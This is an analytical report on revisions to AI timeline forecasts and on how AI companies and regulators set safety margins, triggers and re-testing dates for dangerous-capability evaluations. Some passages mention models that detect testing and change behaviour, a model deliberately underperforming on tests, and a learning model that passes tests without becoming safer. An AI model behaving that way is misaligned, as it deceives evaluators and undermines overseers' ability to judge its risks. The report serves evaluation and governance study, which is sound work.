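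This revision was mostly a response to new evidence in METR's report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which fits a simple calculation (2^0.8 = 1.74). Even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, which was the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%.

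Simple extrapolations then gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Another method kept the August model but discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate, and the median date in the remaining futures was February 2027.

I put little weight on the February date. It depends on a small and unusual group of simulations from a model that had just failed badly, and the authors could not decide why it failed. It also depends on METR's central estimate. Across METR's full range of 1.3-fold to threefold, the same calculation gives a range of 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold for the part due to AI. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2-fold in May, the model gave later dates.

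### Was the November news really new?

Zvi Mowshowitz argues that many of the November revisions corrected earlier failures to update, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing a faster pace. In Nordhaus's terms, he is accusing the forecasters of inefficiency. His best evidence, given in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report.

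That criticism is fair for anyone who ignored the estimate in September, but weaker for the August forecast, which came out before the estimate. The AI Futures Project planned to update its dates every quarter, so a delay between new evidence and a revised forecast does not show when the forecasters changed their minds. Mowshowitz also thinks some people are now overreacting, and he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

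Naam would object to the revision for a different reason, since he thinks benchmark trends provide little information about work inside AI companies. His criticism applies most directly to the April update, which relied on METR's time horizons. The November update relied on benchmark scores too, but METR also had interviews and internal data.

Kokotajlo moved his published dates later twice (during the writing of *AI 2027* and over the rest of 2025) and then earlier three times. In three of the four pairs of consecutive revisions, both revisions went in the same direction. If coin flips had decided each direction, at least three pairs would match 31% of the time, so the pattern is no evidence that he is slow to update.

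The reasons for the revisions are more informative than their directions. In December 2025, the group moved its model's dates later, largely because it expected AI to speed up research less. In November 2026, it moved them earlier because AI seemed to be speeding up research much more than the model allowed. The December change may have been reasonable on the evidence at the time, but if METR is right, it moved the dates the wrong way.

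### Cotra's revision

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It compared the training of AI with the computation done by brains and by evolution. Her median forecast for when such AI would arrive was about 2050. In August 2022, she moved it to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*.

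The milestone was 30 years away in her first forecast and 18 years away in the second. She revised the forecast partly because of new evidence, including continued progress from larger models and a few surprisingly fast advances, and partly because her thinking had changed. She now used a more specific and somewhat lower bar for transformative AI, and she thought training it might cost less than she had assumed. Her post doesn't include enough information to divide the ten-year shift in the forecast date between these causes.

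In November 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, said that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy (quoted by thezvi). That is a judgment about the present, so it can't be added to her series of forecast dates.

### How often dates moved each way

| Forecast | Between | Direction | Size | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, every task | 2016 and 2022 | Earlier | 1 year | No shared reason; new respondents |
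| AI Impacts, every task | 2022 and 2023 | Earlier | 13 years | No shared reason; new respondents and more venues |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | 2016 and 2022 | Later | about 28 years | No shared reason; new respondents |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | 2022 and 2023 | Earlier | 48 years | No shared reason; new respondents and more venues |
| Cotra, transformative AI | 2020 and 2022 | Earlier | 10 years | New evidence, lower bar, cheaper training |
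| Metaculus, AGI questions | Years up to 2025 | Earlier | From 50 years away to 5 | No shared reason |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2025 and July 2026 | Later | 16 months | No shared reason |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | Writing of *AI 2027* | Later | 1 year | Not stated with the dates |
| AI Futures Project's model, full coding automation | Previous model and December 2025 | Later | 3 to 5 years | New model with less speed-up from AI |
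| Kokotajlo and Lifland, Automated Coder | January and April 2026 | Earlier | about 1.5 years | New test results; lower bar (Kokotajlo) |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, Automated Coder | April and August 2026 | Earlier | 5 to 7 months | New methods and evidence |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, Superhuman AI Researcher | August and November 2026 | Earlier | about 1 to 3 years | METR's report on Anthropic |

The forecast date moved earlier in eight of the 12 rows and later in four. If each row were an independent coin flip, a split at least this uneven would occur 39% of the time. But the rows aren't independent, since four come from the same three surveys and five from one small group. The Metaculus row for the years up to 2025 also combines many revisions into one.

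These forecasts also do not represent all assessments of AI, because they come from people who think about AI timelines enough to publish more than one date and who attract enough attention for others to keep track. Someone who wrote in 2019 that AI would never pass a medical exam, and then dropped the subject, would not appear in a count of revisions.

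## Setting safety margins and dates for re-testing

A company that tests a model for dangerous abilities relies on the result until it tests again, and AI will usually improve in the meantime. A safety assessment can allow for this with four things:

- a safety margin, the gap left between measured capability and a danger threshold to cover improvement before the next test
- a trigger, an event that calls for a new test sooner than planned
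- a forecast of when models will reach the threshold
- an expiry date, after which nobody should rely on the old result

### How much growth fits between two tests

The table applies the earlier formula for projecting METR's time horizons to the gap between two tests. It uses doubling times of about four months (the recent estimate) and seven months (the original estimate).

| Months between tests | Growth if horizons double every four months | Growth if they double every seven months |
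|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 | 8 times | 3.3 times |

Suppose a company decides that a 40-hour horizon would be dangerous, and its best model measures 10 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the company's best model will reach 28 hours in six months, so waiting that long to re-test seems safe. But if measurement error means the true horizon today could be 20 hours, it could reach 57 hours by then.

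In that case the threshold is one doubling away, and the assessment should expire within four months. If a test takes a month and new safeguards take another, the next test has to start within two months. To keep a six-month gap, the company would need a measured horizon below about seven hours (40 / (2 × 2.8)).

Allowing a factor of two for measurement error is not especially cautious, since the upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was about five times the central estimate.

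The calculation also assumes smooth growth. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that a margin works only if warning signs appear well before the dangerous ability does and testers look often enough to catch them. Nobody can yet predict how large the gap between the warning signs and the ability will be, and the two could appear at the same time.

### Why a longer horizon doesn't translate directly into danger

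The 40-hour threshold is invented, and nobody knows of a time horizon at which models become dangerous. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so a longer horizon is weak evidence that a model has become more capable in other fields, such as biology.

Even for a single kind of harm, the danger depends on how often the model has to succeed. Someone breaking into computer systems can often try again, so a model that succeeds one time in 20 might be enough. Sabotage that has to go unnoticed needs a much more reliable model.

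An attacker may also lack something the model can't supply. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body, calls this a bottleneck. If novices can't make a biological weapon because they lack laboratory skills, a model that gets better at programming doesn't help them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used task length only as an early warning. Once a model could do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks on its own, Anthropic would start testing for the actual thresholds. One of these was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, yet Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model had not crossed this threshold. The company added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than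 it would like.

### Why a yearly report was too slow

According to Bengio and colleagues, the length of software tasks that the best AI systems could complete half the time rose from about 40 minutes in January 2025, when the first International AI Safety Report came out, to over two hours that August. It at least tripled in seven months, doubling roughly every four and a half months. The editors therefore added shorter Key Updates between the yearly editions.

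The first Key Update, in October 2025, added newer scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for example, scores had risen from about 75% to 85%. The update also changed the explanation for progress, saying that developers had achieved most of the gains by training models to reason, without larger training runs.

The first Key Update reported that some models could detect when they were being tested and change their behaviour. But it also reported that success rates on realistic workplace tests, such as simulated customer service, were still below 40%, and that effects on the labour market as a whole were limited. A second Key Update, on safeguards and risk management, followed in November 2025.

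### Company rules for testing again

Progress without larger training runs is awkward for rules that schedule tests by computing power, as the first company rules did. They used effective compute, which adjusts computing power for better algorithms:

- OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled.
- Anthropic's 2023 policy called for them after a fourfold rise or three months.
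- Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for them at every sixfold rise and every three months of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses ninefold annual growth in effective compute as an example. At that pace, effective compute doubles in just under four months, quadruples in about seven and a half, and rises sixfold in about ten. The time limits were meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better elicitation, which Anthropic had no good way to measure in units of compute.

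In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its tests from three months to six. Its latest tests had finished three days late, and some had left out basic elicitation such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic found that the shorter interval had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. With a four-month doubling time, the change allows 1.7 times as much growth between tests. It is therefore worthwhile only if the ability that thorough tests find and rushed ones miss is at least as large as the extra growth.

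In the same revision, Anthropic replaced a fixed safety margin with a requirement to forecast informally how much results would improve before the next round of tests. Under the old rule, tests had to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute short of the threshold, which was more than the fourfold gap between tests. Anthropic admitted that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish this margin, and said that the science was too immature to support a precise figure. This is a fair reason to doubt the figure of six, but it does not justify dropping a numerical margin altogether, because outsiders can check a sixfold margin more easily than a judgment that a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

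*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticizes Anthropic for promising only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, when it should have committed to a full assessment at least every six months. Replying to a separate criticism about weak elicitation, an Anthropic employee accepted that the earlier tests had missed a significant amount of ability, but said the models were so far below the thresholds that the risk of crossing them was still low. That is a legitimate use of a safety margin, but the part of the margin that covers weak testing can't also cover later growth in ability.

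Anthropic's 2026 policy replaced the fourfold and six-month triggers with Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months whether or not it has released a new model. The company also promises a separate analysis if it judges that a model it is releasing is significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, or that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. In the second case, the analysis is due within 30 days.

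A Risk Report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If the next report appears six months later, readers could by then be relying on information that is seven months old, which is long enough for 3.4-fold growth if the doubling time is four months.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties tests mainly to releases, including large changes to models already in use. Reviewers follow up automated tests with in-depth assessments, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. When releases are only weeks apart, testing at each release can be more frequent than a six-month limit would require.

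Google DeepMind's 2025 framework comes closest to the margin calculation above. The company sets alert thresholds to flag models that might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests. It says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress becomes too fast for the margin.

### Which rules are binding

All three company frameworks are voluntary. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not increase. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by a lead author on Anthropic's rewrite, says it had been easy to get the impression that the company had committed to pausing unilaterally under some conditions, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The new policy also includes a public list of safety goals, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*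 notes that these are not hard commitments either.

The EU's AI Act is law, and it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers who don't sign it still have to obey the Act, but they can show compliance by other means. Signatories agree to:

- estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing ones
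- leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvement after the assessment
- run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by time or training compute
- send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions

The Code covers a forecast, a margin, a trigger and a date, but leaves the size of the margin to the developer. At the faster doubling time, six months is long enough for 2.8-fold growth, so a small margin would run out before the next report.

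In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) says it meets such requirements through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI likewise has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as focused on "specific regulatory obligations". These documents are a more useful starting point than the better-known voluntary ones for learning which promises a regulator might enforce.

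### Applying safeguards without proof of danger

Tests often can't show whether a model has a dangerous ability. Under precautionary classification, a company applies the safeguards anyway. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

Bengio and colleagues give several examples from 2025 of companies releasing models with stronger protections related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4, OpenAI for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and Google DeepMind for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. None of the companies had proved that its model was dangerous.

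Precaution can make sense even when the danger is unlikely. If safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm from a dangerous model, they are worth applying whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. A company can therefore classify a model as dangerous while believing it probably isn't, so the classification is not proof of what AI can do.

OpenAI's cybersecurity decisions in 2026 show how quickly the evidence can change. Its framework has two levels, High and Critical. High calls for safeguards before release, and Critical also calls for them during development. In February, as a precaution, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first model it had launched at that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by August the company had "preliminary evidence" that Astra,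 then unreleased, might be Critical.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning meant for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Many projects involving Astra or cybersecurity stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, about seven months after the first High designation. A yearly assessment made in January would have missed both designations.

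OpenAI was also rewriting the framework in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. New monitoring, now mandatory for its most capable training runs, added about 20% to their computing costs. The company may already have had a dangerous model while it was still revising its rules for such models. Anthropic faced a similar problem in 2023, when it left its higher safety levels undefined because early definitions "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". Even a rough forecast of when a model will reach the threshold gives a company a deadline for writing the rules.

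Precautionary classification is also less useful for persuading others. Anthropic found that it could make only a weak case for action by governments and other companies when it was unsure whether its models had crossed its thresholds.

### What an easy test can't rule out

A saturated test can't show that a model lacks an ability, because a model that passes could be barely good enough to do so or far better.

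Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risks are low. Passing these tests doesn't prove that the risks are high, either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, especially because more powerful models had become available by the time the trial ended.

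Claude Opus 4.6 also reached the top of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research. The company's conclusion that the model couldn't replace an entry-level researcher then depended on a survey of 16 of its own researchers. Their opinions are relevant evidence, but outsiders have good reason to want something more independent.

David Slater of the testing company Armadin told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026) that public cybersecurity benchmarks were "totally saturated" by late 2025. He also said that existing tests measure only the most basic skills and are far from showing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. A model with a perfect score could therefore be harmless in practice or very dangerous.

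A company can get around this by comparing a new model with an older one it has already judged safe. If the new model is weaker in every area, it is probably safe too. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this check for models below the frontier. The check doesn't work for a new best model, because there is no stronger model to compare it with.

Harder tests are the other option, but having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. By the time the test was ready, models might also be too capable for it to measure.

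Barnett and Thiergart note that even a clear failure on a test is reassuring only if the harmful task requires the tested skill and the testers draw out the model's full ability. A model that deliberately does badly would break the second condition.

### When the tested model changes

A test result can go out of date even if the developer never releases another model. Users can add tools, give the model more computing time or train it further. Slater says Armadin's AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, thanks to additional training and human expertise. Re-testing only every six months would have missed this improvement.

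Anthropic's 2025 policy included a safety margin in case customers fine-tuned a model, or thieves stole and modified it, in the months after a test. The margin covered only techniques available to a moderately resourced group, and the company acknowledged that their effects were very hard to estimate. The margin needed can be large. In the earlier example, if better tools could double the model's horizon, the highest safe measurement for a six-month gap would fall from about seven hours to three and a half.

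Future models might also change through ordinary use. Today's models generally don't. Even when a chatbot remembers a user's name, it is looking it up in stored text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers a coding assistant that keeps learning from its users. Some users object when it refuses a request, most of them with legitimate reasons. The assistant gradually learns to refuse less often, so after six months the results of its original safety test no longer describe it.

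The article suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the tested version before it must be re-tested, and stating how long each result is valid. Under constant testing, a model that learns from everything it sees might learn to pass the tests without becoming safer.

The article said in January 2026 that frontier models did not yet learn this way at scale, so new tools and further training are more urgent reasons to re-test. A company can prepare for all of these changes by stating which version, tools and computing budget a test covers, and treating the result as expired once any of them changes substantially.
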